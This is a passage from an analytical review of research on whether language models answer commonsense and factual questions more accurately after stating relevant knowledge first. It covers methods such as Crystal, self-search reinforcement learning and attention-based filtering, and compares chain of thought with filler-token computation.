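Crystal beat direct answering by 1.7 to 2.5 points on seen tests and by 2.0 to 4.3 points on unseen ones. The gains on unseen tests were very uneven. For the largest model, about two thirds of the total gain came from three of the fifteen tests, including NumerSense, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 41.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on four others.

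Reinforcement learning, the most elaborate part of the method, added only 0.5 to 0.6 points on seen tests, between a fifth and about a third of the gain. Crystal had already made most of the gain after learning from GPT-3's statements. There is some doubt about the cause, because the directly trained models never saw those statements, which may have taught Crystal new facts as well as how to state facts it already knew. Crystal also combines answers based on ten statements, while the directly trained models answer only once. A control with irrelevant statements, like those in the 2021 experiments, would have helped to separate these effects.

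The smallest directly trained model also outscored Rainier with UnifiedQA, 65.07% to 62.58% on the same ten tests. UnifiedQA had not been trained on five of them, so this isn't a fair comparison of direct answering and knowledge introspection. It does show that ordinary training on the right kind of question can be more useful than a helper that writes statements for a model without that training.

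### Does leaving out direct answering make Crystal use its knowledge?

Liu and colleagues chose not to train Crystal to answer questions without a knowledge statement. They were concerned that it would then also answer without using the knowledge when a statement was present. To test this choice, they added direct answering to the first training stage of the 770-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on seen tests fell from 66.16% to 65.36%. They think the model probably answered without relying on the knowledge.

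The result is a reason to leave out the direct objective if the goal is accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that Crystal uses the knowledge it states, because the experiment measured only how often answers were right. Adding a third task also leaves less training for the other two, which could lower accuracy by 0.8 points even if the model treats its statements the same way. The researchers report this comparison for only one model size and one training stage.

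Even without the direct objective, Crystal can learn to ignore a statement. Its answering step always receives the full question, and its training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the model used the statement. If the question alone is enough to find the answer, training does not favor using the statement. Crystal's wrong answer about the anemometer, for example, came from a model trained without the direct objective.

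Leaving direct answering out of training may also distort Crystal's reward. The reward compares Crystal's answer when given a statement with its answer when given an empty one, but Crystal was never trained to answer with an empty statement. It may do unusually badly in that case, which would make ordinary statements look more helpful than they are.

### Rewarding the knowledge itself

The rewards for Rainier and Crystal depend only on answers, so a false statement that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as a true one. Huang and colleagues instead selected training examples partly by checking whether the stated knowledge was correct. They argued that a general fact is easier to verify than a chain of reasoning about one particular question, because reference works contain the fact but not the reasoning.

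The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama3-8B and gave it passages from a collection based on Wikipedia. The model wrote a question about each passage, then the knowledge needed to answer it, and then reasoning that used this knowledge. In the first round, GPT-4 gave the knowledge and the reasoning separate scores from 0 to 10, checking the knowledge against the passage. The researchers kept examples that scored at least 8 and trained the model on them. They also trained the model to score examples, so that in later rounds it could select its own training data using the passages as a reference.

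The untrained model averaged 52.79% accuracy over six tests when it stated its knowledge first. Its average rose to 54.35% after the first round of training and to 56.54% after the fourth. A comparison model, trained on reasoning it had written itself without stating knowledge separately, averaged 49.88%. In one example, the model was asked how many three-digit positive integers there are. Before training, it stated a faulty rule about choosing and arranging digits and answered 999. After training, it stated that you count the integers in a range by subtracting the smallest from the largest and adding 1, and it correctly answered 900.

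Huang and colleagues tested whether the model had simply learned new facts from GPT-4 and the passages. They trained other copies on the passages, on GPT-4's scores, or on the general instruction data mixed into every round. None did as well as the model after its first round, and the researchers conclude that the gains come from better use of existing knowledge. However, the general data alone brought the average to 53.87%, so it could account for about two thirds of the first round's improvement. The later rounds are better evidence for the method because they added another 2.2 points with the model judging its own work.

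*RING* (2026) makes the accuracy of the recalled text part of the reward. It describes a method for adding new knowledge to a model and then training the model to recall it from its weights. The model first recites a stored passage and then answers. It earns rewards for following this order, for answering correctly and for reciting text that matches the right passage. The match depends on exact wording, so a loose paraphrase earns less than an accurate recitation. This kind of reward requires knowing in advance which passage the model should recall, and for most everyday questions nobody has specified the right fact.

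*Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler form of training that labels the knowledge without rewarding it. Each training example breaks a solution into steps, with one special marker before each recalled fact and another before each piece of reasoning. The model learns to produce these markers itself, so a reader can pick out the facts from a longer chain of thought. However, the markers don't ensure that the facts are correct or show that the answer depends on them.

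### Reinforcement learning for recall

More recent work applies reinforcement learning to factual questions without first training the model to imitate a larger model's statements. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has Llama models simulate web searches. In one continuous text, the model reasons about the question, writes a search query, writes its own "search results" from memory and gives an answer. It can repeat the search any number of times. The results serve as knowledge statements, except that they often contain the answer.

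The reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format. The model attempts each question five times, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts with a reward above the average of the five. The table gives average accuracy over six tests of factual questions.

| Llama model | Direct answering, no further training | Chain of thought, no further training | Reinforcement learning with chain of thought | Reinforcement learning with self-search |
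|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 12.9 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 21.7 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 43.1 |

The last two columns give the most useful comparison, because the models in both went through reinforcement learning. Writing recalled information in a separate, labelled place added 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. The gains over untrained models are harder to interpret, because Fan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, and training can teach a model the expected wording as well as the facts.

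Fan and colleagues also tried training the system while a frozen, untrained copy of the model wrote the search results. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 43.1% to 22.4%, lower than it scored with chain of thought before any training. Rainier had trained successfully with a frozen model, but that model answered the questions rather than writing the knowledge. The drop fits Crystal's premise that the two steps should adapt to each other, although the researchers also saw training collapse after about 100 steps, so the problem may partly be instability.

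More surprisingly, accuracy improved in a second experiment when the researchers left the words of the search results out of the calculation that updates the model during training. The updates then act directly on the model's reasoning, queries and answers, while the recalled text changes only because the same weights produce it. In this system, learning to write better queries may matter more than learning to state knowledge better.

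Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, left the form of the recalled text to the model. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA and rewarded only correct final answers, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Before training, the model answered 45.2% of questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Training raised the accuracy with reasoning to 70.0%. Accuracy also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, which were not used in training.

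These scores come from a measure that tolerates some extra wording. When Ma and Hewitt required an exact match, the gain on TriviaQA was 27.1 points instead of 9.9, which shows that much of an apparent improvement in knowledge can be an improvement in phrasing. They also trained a copy of the original model on that model's successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and it reached only 63.8%.

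The training did not make the reasoning more informative to a reader. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." In another case, the trained model guessed Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly placing a dam in Mexico. Ma and Hewitt observe that the trained model often just reaches the right answer sooner. They point out that the text that best helps a model recall a fact need not make sense to people. A reward for correct answers does not encourage statements like "Cows produce milk" if a bare guess works as well.

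Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* told three models to give only a short answer and rewarded them when it was correct. It removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models could not memorize the answers. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.15% to 46.39%. With supervised training on correct answers, the method used for Crystal's direct-answering baseline, it scored 29.45%.

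The models seem to have had most of the facts before training. After training, they answered a question correctly within one or two attempts about as often as they had within 16 or 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, the untrained models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training took correct answers that the models had rarely produced and made them the most likely responses. It worked poorly on SimpleQA, a test so hard that the models almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

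When a model trained to state knowledge gives better answers, some of the improvement might come from the training alone. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt trained a direct-answering model with reinforcement learning for comparison. In the closest available comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.0% on Natural Questions after self-search training and 46.4% after direct-answer training. The two groups used different training questions, and Fan and colleagues scored answers more strictly, so this small difference is not a reliable measure of how much the stated knowledge adds.

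## When does stating knowledge raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Most of the gains from prompting and training came from models that got many questions wrong without help. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Benefit from Knowledge Introspection in Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether stronger models benefit too. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to five of Meta's Llama models, released in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing its own statements with generated knowledge prompting. Six of the tests are in the earlier table, and the other two are the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions.

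One CommonsenseQA example shows how a statement can lead a model to the wrong answer. James bought beer for minors and didn't even get paid for it, and the question is why this was bad. The model wrote "James did not receive any payment for his work" and then chose "have no money" instead of the correct answer, "broken law". The statement is consistent with the question, but it repeats a side detail and draws the answer towards that detail.

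The table gives average accuracy over the eight tests and the change on each model's worst and best tests. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Direct answering | Knowledge stated first | Average change | Worst test | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.45 | 57.93 | +3.48 | +0.06 (PIQA) | +6.96 (CommonsenseQA) |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.94 | 67.44 | +3.50 | −0.93 (PIQA) | +7.80 (OpenBookQA) |
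| Llama-2-70B | 71.24 | 73.03 | +1.79 | −1.19 (PIQA) | +3.73 (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.60 | 75.53 | −0.07 | −4.90 (PIQA) | +3.87 (Winogrande) |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.09 | 83.72 | −2.37 | −7.40 (OpenBookQA) | +8.44 (Winogrande) |

Zhao and colleagues call this the introspection paradox. A model that knows more should be able to state better knowledge, yet the strongest model lost accuracy by stating its knowledge. The models' ability is a more likely explanation than some other difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, even though all three Llama-2 models gained accuracy and neither Llama-3 model did. Stating knowledge helped Llama-2-70B less than the smaller Llama-2 models, and the effect was also worse for the larger of the two Llama-3 models.

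Stating knowledge lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on all six tests where it scored above 80% when answering directly. It raised the model's accuracy on the other two, CommonsenseQA 2.0 and Winogrande, where its direct scores were 75.91% and 69.46%. The gain on Winogrande was the largest in the experiment, so strong models can benefit too. The three Llama-2 models scored between 50% and 53% on Winogrande, barely better than guessing, and stating knowledge added no more than 2.5 points. They may have been unable to use a relevant fact even when it was stated.

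A test's difficulty only partly explains whether stating knowledge helps. For four of the five models, stating knowledge had its worst effect on PIQA. Llama-2-13B answered 77% of PIQA's questions correctly without stated knowledge and lost about a point with it, while on ARC's easy questions it started from 79% and gained three points. A general fact may be less useful for choosing between two procedures, as PIQA requires.

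The way the models received the statements may also have contributed to the losses. The 2021 maximum rule usually preserves a direct answer that the model is very confident in. Zhao and colleagues instead listed the statements in the prompt and told the model to choose an answer "based on the given explanations", which removes that protection.

### Few errors to fix, many right answers to lose

To explain the pattern, Zhao and colleagues sorted the statements into useful and harmful ones and measured how often each kind changed an answer:

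gain rate = P(direct answer wrong and new answer right | useful statement)

risk rate = P(direct answer right and new answer wrong | harmful statement)

The gain rate is the share of useful statements that correct an answer, and the risk rate is the share of harmful statements that mislead the model. Across the five models, gain rates ranged from roughly 5% to 9% and risk rates from roughly 10% to 22%. Stronger models tended to have lower gain rates and higher risk rates, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that they benefit less from useful knowledge and are more vulnerable to harmful knowledge.

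The gain and risk rates also depend on how many answers were right to begin with, so they don't establish that a strong model is easier to mislead. Suppose one model answers 50% of questions correctly and another 90%. For both, useful statements correct a fifth of the wrong answers, and harmful statements make a fifth of the right ones wrong. The weaker model then has a gain rate of 10% and a risk rate of 10%. The stronger one has a gain rate of 2% and a risk rate of 18%, even though both models respond to statements in the same way.

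If four in five statements are useful, the weaker model gains 8 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 6, while the stronger model gains 1.6 and loses 3.6, for a net loss of 2. These effects are similar to the real results. The paradox may be fully explained by the fact that a strong model has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose. For instance, Llama-3-70B got only 2.3% of ARC's easy questions wrong when it answered directly, so even perfect statements could have added at most 2.3 points, and its accuracy actually fell by 5.2 points when it stated knowledge first.

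A fairer measure of vulnerability would count only questions that a model answers correctly by itself. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this for six models, using text supplied by the researchers instead of statements written by the model. False text about the right subject led the models to a particular wrong option on 75% of these questions. True text that didn't apply to the question did so on 29%. Much of that 29% comes from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the wrong option on 73% of its questions, while the other five did so on 16% to 26%.

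True but inapplicable statements also cause problems for the gain and risk rates. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each statement from 0 to 2 for correctness and for relevance, and Zhao and colleagues classed a statement as harmful only if both scores were below 2. A true statement with no bearing on the question therefore counts as useful, as does a false one that supports the answer. The scoring instructions also accept a trivial paraphrase of the question and answer as relevant, which allows answer leakage. The two rates leave out useful statements that mislead the model and harmful ones that rectify its answer.

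With these labels, Zhao and colleagues found that models wrote useful statements more often on harder tests. They looked only at questions a model had answered wrongly without help, and about 80% to 98% of the statements for these questions were labelled useful. This fits the gains on Winogrande, but such high percentages on questions the models had got wrong also suggest that the criteria for the label are loose.

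Their third measure is the change in the model's uncertainty about its answer:

information gain = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, K)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. With two options, it is 1 bit if each has a probability of 0.5 and about 0.47 bits if one has 0.9 and the other 0.1. A statement that moves the model from the even split to the uneven one has an information gain of 0.53 bits, whether or not the favoured option is correct. Statements tended to make weaker models more certain and stronger models less certain, especially if the statements were harmful. Zhao and colleagues think the statements conflict with what a strong model would otherwise have answered. That seems plausible for a case like James and the beer, although a model that starts out nearly certain also has much more room to become less certain than to become more certain.

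### Where harmful statements come from

When a model writes a word, its attention mechanism gives a weight to each earlier word in the text. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier word affected the output. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an attribution method, which raises the weights from zero to their actual values in small steps and measures how strongly the output responds at each step:

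attribution = A × ∫₀¹ [∂F(αA) / ∂A] dα

A is an attention weight, F is the model's output, and α is the fraction of the weight in use. Adding up these scores shows how much the words of the question influenced the words of the statement.

The question influenced harmful statements more than useful ones, particularly in the model's middle layers. Its influence on harmful statements was also concentrated on fewer pairs of words. For a question about a man with a fear of illness who never visited certain friends, Llama-2-7B wrote "The man had a fear of hospitals." For a question about someone who regrets taking a fight after seeing his opponent, it wrote "Opponents in a fight usually have a weapon." In both cases the model seems to have relied on a few words without taking the whole situation into account.

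The evidence for this is a correlation. A statement that copies words from the question will show strong links to those words, so concentrated attention could be a sign of copying and not the reason the statement is poor. Zhao and colleagues also compared concentration in the layer where useful and harmful statements differed most in total influence, so the contrast may be weaker across the whole model.

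### Discarding and rewriting doubtful statements

Zhao and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. In the first stage, knowledge detection, the system discards statements that are likely to be wrong or irrelevant. It estimates correctness from how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote the statement, and relevance by comparing the model's internal representations of the statement and the question. The threshold for keeping a statement varies with the model's ability and the difficulty of the test, and the researchers calibrated it by hand. A false statement can still pass if the model writes it confidently.

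The second stage, knowledge regeneration, has the model write a replacement while the system spreads its attention more evenly. It divides the raw attention scores by a temperature τ before converting them into weights:

τ = 1 + 1.7 × (1 − H / H_max)

H is the entropy of the current attention weights and H_max is its highest possible value. If attention is already even, τ is 1 and nothing changes. If a part of the model puts 99% of its attention on one of two words, τ is about 2.6 and that share falls to about 86%. Before using the new statement, the system checks it in the same way as the old one.

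When the model rewrote harmful statements, DeepSeek-V3's average score for them rose from 0.31 to 1.38 out of 2 for correctness and from 0.63 to 1.24 for relevance. Useful statements got slightly worse when rewritten, with relevance falling from 1.84 to 1.50. Some of the improvement in harmful statements would probably have occurred anyway, since the researchers selected them for their low scores and a fresh attempt is likely to do better. To show that smoother attention caused the improvement, the researchers would also have needed rewrites made with the model's attention unchanged.

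The table compares average accuracy over the eight tests. For Rainier and Crystal, the trained models wrote the statements and the Llama model answered.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 54.4 | 63.9 | 71.2 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| Chain of thought | 51.2 | 61.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 86.6 |
| Self-talk | 50.8 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 84.1 |
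| Generated knowledge prompting | 57.9 | 67.4 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 83.7 |
| ZEBRA | 58.2 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 82.9 |
| Rainier's statements | 54.9 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| Crystal's statements (11 billion parameters) | 57.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 83.1 |
| Detection only | 56.5 | 67.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Detection and regeneration | 56.8 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 86.6 |

The full remedy beats direct answering for every model and has the highest average for three of the five. On Llama-3-70B, it ties at an average of 86.6% with plain chain of thought, which needs no thresholds or access to the model's internals. On Llama-2-7B, it scores 56.8%, below ZEBRA, Crystal and generated knowledge prompting (57.9%). For this model, the filter evidently removes too many statements that would have helped.

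The same thing happens to the strongest model on Winogrande. Llama-3-70B scored 69.5% when answering directly, 75.5% with chain of thought and 77.9% with unfiltered statements, but only 71.9% with the filter. The filter prevents the large losses on tests like QASC mostly by returning the model to direct answering, which removes most of the gain on Winogrande.

Llama-3-70B would have done better with a much simpler rule. Stating knowledge only on the two tests where this helped, and answering the rest directly, would have given it an average of about 87.3%. Choosing those tests requires hindsight, but a developer could approximate the choice using each test's training questions, which the remedy already uses to set its scales. For the three middle models, the remedy beats even the hindsight rule by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the filter seems to pick out some good statements within a test.

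There should be more to gain from deciding question by question whether to state knowledge, because questions in the same test vary greatly. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by how many facts a model needed in its shortest correct line of reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.1% of the easiest third of CommonsenseQA correctly and 59.3% of the hardest third. "Where do all animals live?", for example, looks trivial but requires ruling out places such as zoos and meadows, where only some animals live. Stating knowledge might well help with the hard third and hurt with the easy third, and an average over the whole test would hide both effects.

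The results for Rainier suggest that an old helper model can lower a new model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues had found that Rainier's statements helped an answering model four times its size. But they lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-70B, which is about 90 times Rainier's size, by 6.3 points, more than Llama's own statements did.

### Does chain of thought do better?

In the Llama experiment, chain of thought had almost the opposite effect to knowledge statements. It lowered the average accuracy of the two weakest models by about three points and raised the average accuracy of the other three by half a point or less. One possible reason is that a model writing free-form reasoning can reconsider a fact or set it aside, while the prompt with knowledge statements includes an instruction to rely on them. A weak model may also produce reasoning too poor to be useful. In one failure, the model's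 only reasoning was that the answer would be related to the person's needs.

The small gains are consistent with a much broader study, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

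Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests of chain of thought on 14 models from several developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. Sprague and colleagues explain that chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out and track a series of exact steps. Questions like those in CommonsenseQA have few such steps. They add that even a small gain doesn't come from a fair comparison, because direct answering uses much less computation and could be run several times with the same amount.

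The commonsense average combines quite different results. On average, the 14 models lost 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and gained 2.3 on Winogrande. The largest gain, 4.3 points, was on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions were designed to require several unstated steps. Llama-3-70B showed the same contrast between CommonsenseQA and Winogrande when it stated knowledge, so the effect of the test is not limited to Llama models or to knowledge statements.

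On commonsense questions, the effect of chain of thought depends less clearly on a model's ability. It raised the score of Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, by 3.5 points, but lowered the score of the even weaker Llama 2 by half a point. Among the strongest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.5 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2.1.

### Later models

The gain and risk rates, the attention finding and the two-stage remedy have been tested only on Llama models released in 2024 or earlier. Tests on later models mostly compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of stating a fact. An exception is Ying and colleagues' experiment, in which writing facts as triples barely helped Qwen2.5-7B before special training.

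Some tests come close to isolating the effect of stating knowledge, because a single fact settles the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a test in which a model judges whether a claim about sport is plausible, which often depends on knowing which sport an athlete plays. Chain of thought raised the accuracy of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on this test by 7 to 11 points, but slightly lowered the accuracy of four of them on social questions. Without chain of thought, the models scored 66% to 80% on sport and 79% to 90% on social questions, so here too the gains were larger where the models had more errors to fix.

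*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that asking Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model from 2025, for chain of thought changed its accuracy by less than one point on each of five general and commonsense tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained 17 to 37 points on four of the five. Its scores when answering directly were remarkably low, including 41% on a test where the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90%. It may need to reason in order to answer at all, or it may have failed to give its direct answers in the expected form. In either case, its gain is probably weak evidence of the value of stating a fact.

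A request to think step by step also makes less difference to models that reason by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that this request modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Models with built-in reasoning gained little and took 20% to 80% longer.

Reasoning can lower accuracy on easy tasks outside commonsense tests. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), models that reasoned scored 4.8 points lower at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, but 2.0 points higher at the harder task of recognising particular emotions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier benchmark, where reasoning helped little on simple factual and general-knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*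 (2026) found that, on tests of what other people believe or intend, reasoning models did better than comparable ordinary models on one test and worse on another. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) found that longer thinking did not consistently improve factual accuracy in most of the 14 reasoning models tested.

A model can lose accuracy by continuing to write after it reaches the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking and finds that reasoning models often continue well beyond the point where their text supports the correct answer. The risk is greater when a model must write out an answer instead of choosing an option, because it has to preserve the answer through all the later text. A short knowledge statement leaves less room for this, though even one sentence can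 be enough to lose a right answer, as in the example of James and the beer.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 questions that people find easy but models often get wrong. Extended thinking raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%. Each gain amounts to nine or ten more correct responses out of 300. GPT-5.4 improved by 26.7 points on questions about social intent and fell by the same amount on questions about everyday physics, but each category has only five questions, so different questions could easily change these figures.

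In one question, Tang asked models whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang argues that models have the knowledge that the car must be at the agency but fail to use it. Stating this fact before answering might therefore help even a strong model, but Tang compared only thinking with not thinking and did not test separate knowledge statements.

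## Why would writing down a fact help a model that already holds it?

When the same model states a fact and then answers the question, writing "Cows produce milk" adds no information it didn't already have, so it is puzzling that the sentence helps at all.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng put the puzzle in mathematical form. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T everything the model writes about the question, and R its final response. Then

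I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The text depends on the correct answer only through the model, and the response depends on it only through the text, so each step can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. If a model learned nothing in training about someone's birthday, the last term is zero, and Fano's inequality implies that the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time over 366 equally likely dates, however much it writes.

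This limit depends on what the weights contain, though, and a direct answer may use only part of that information. Writing more can still help in those cases, so its value depends on how often they occur.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that comes before the fact in the article. In one example, the model reads about the Scottish band Love and Money up to the point where the article names the bassist, and must supply "Bobby Paterson". A second version ends the same passage with a question. The model answers each version eight times without reasoning. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are right.

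To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist and two for the band, with one formal and one conversational wording in each pair. A model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26% to 34%). With reasoning, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find what they have stored, and less often helps them work out or guess the answer.

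The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. A model that passed each of the four questions on a random 92% of facts would fail the recall test on 28% of them. But strictness can't explain the whole gap. Two of the recall questions ask for the same name as the passage (the later name, here the bassist), and GPT-5 passed both for only 82.9% of the facts it had stored. The recovery figures also leave out facts that a model could recall directly but failed to recall when it reasoned.

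Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were much harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be stored. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most visited fifths of pages.

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning, in points | 11.3 | 20.1 |

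Most models were also worse at recalling a fact when the question reversed the order used in the article, such as by asking for the band given the bassist. Yet reversed questions were generally no harder when the models could choose from four options. Seeing the correct answer evidently makes recall much easier. This may help explain why stating knowledge helped strong models so little on multiple-choice tests, where recall fails less often.

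The storage test is evidence that related text can help a model recall a fact. Without reasoning, a model can often complete a fact after reading the passage but fail to give it when asked the question alone. However, people wrote the passage in that test, while in knowledge introspection the model has to write the helpful text itself.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a similar effect inside a model that had learned facts from declarative sentences but never gave them correctly when asked in the form of a list. The researchers kept the list request and replaced only an internal state associated with its form with the state that the declarative form produced. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. A fact can therefore be intact in the weights but unavailable because the request puts the model in the wrong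 state. A knowledge statement may help by putting the model in a better state, although this experiment doesn't show that.

### Combining facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts. To answer the question about cows, it has to connect cows with milk and milk with "nutritious fluid". *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions that required a chain of facts, with their reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names so that memory could not help, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three facts. When they had to rely on memory, they answered only 37% to 64% correctly for chains of two facts and 12% or less for chains of four or more, even though they held every one of these facts individually.

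Writing a fact down can help because models combine facts in text much better than facts in their weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It proves that a simplified model needs extra capacity to answer a multi-step question directly. If the model can write down the intermediate steps, it needs no more capacity than for a single-step question, because it only has to look up one fact at each step.

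This explanation can't account for improvements on questions that require only one fact, since there is nothing to combine.

### Is it the words or the extra computation?

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues mostly studied questions of this kind. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each test had 1,000 questions.

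Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the questions. If each attempt at a question has a 2% chance of being right, pass@1 for that question is 2% and pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A high pass@100 means the model can produce the correct answer, but someone who asks only once gets pass@1 accuracy.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, often by more at higher values of k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Questions labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although too few questions had those labels for a precise comparison.

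One possible explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use internal results from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Any text between the question and the answer therefore adds computation that the model can use for its answer, even if the text is meaningless. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

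The model might perform better in reasoning mode just because of how Google trained it. As a control, the researchers kept it in that mode but wrote "Let me think." only once. It did consistently worse than when they repeated the phrase, so length made a difference. For instance, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model incorrectly answered 2019 with reasoning off. It correctly answered 2018 with reasoning on, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but answered incorrectly with the single phrase.

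On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler did not match the pass@k of real reasoning at any length.

On a single attempt, though, meaningless filler produced most of the gain from reasoning. With ordinary reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Filler produced about three quarters of that gain on the first test and nearly nine tenths on the second. The figures for ordinary reasoning leave out a few questions (25 and 39), too few to change this conclusion. The paper attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to the facts it contains, but this applies to pass@k over many attempts. For someone who asks Gemini 2.5 Flash only once, extra computation seems to matter more than the facts.

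Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a similar effect in open models. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. As in the Gemini experiment, the benefit eventually faded as the filler got longer. A 2023 experiment found no benefit from dots, so this ability may be fairly recent. Qwen 3 480B did not improve at addition, so the ability is not universal.

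Brauer and colleagues also showed that the dots carried information specific to the question. When they copied the model's internal states at the dots from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact, the model gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases. But the extra computation did not always help by improving recall. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts and got the sum wrong, its internal states usually contained both facts but not the sum. Dots also raised its accuracy on systems of equations, which require no stored facts, from 31% to 61%.

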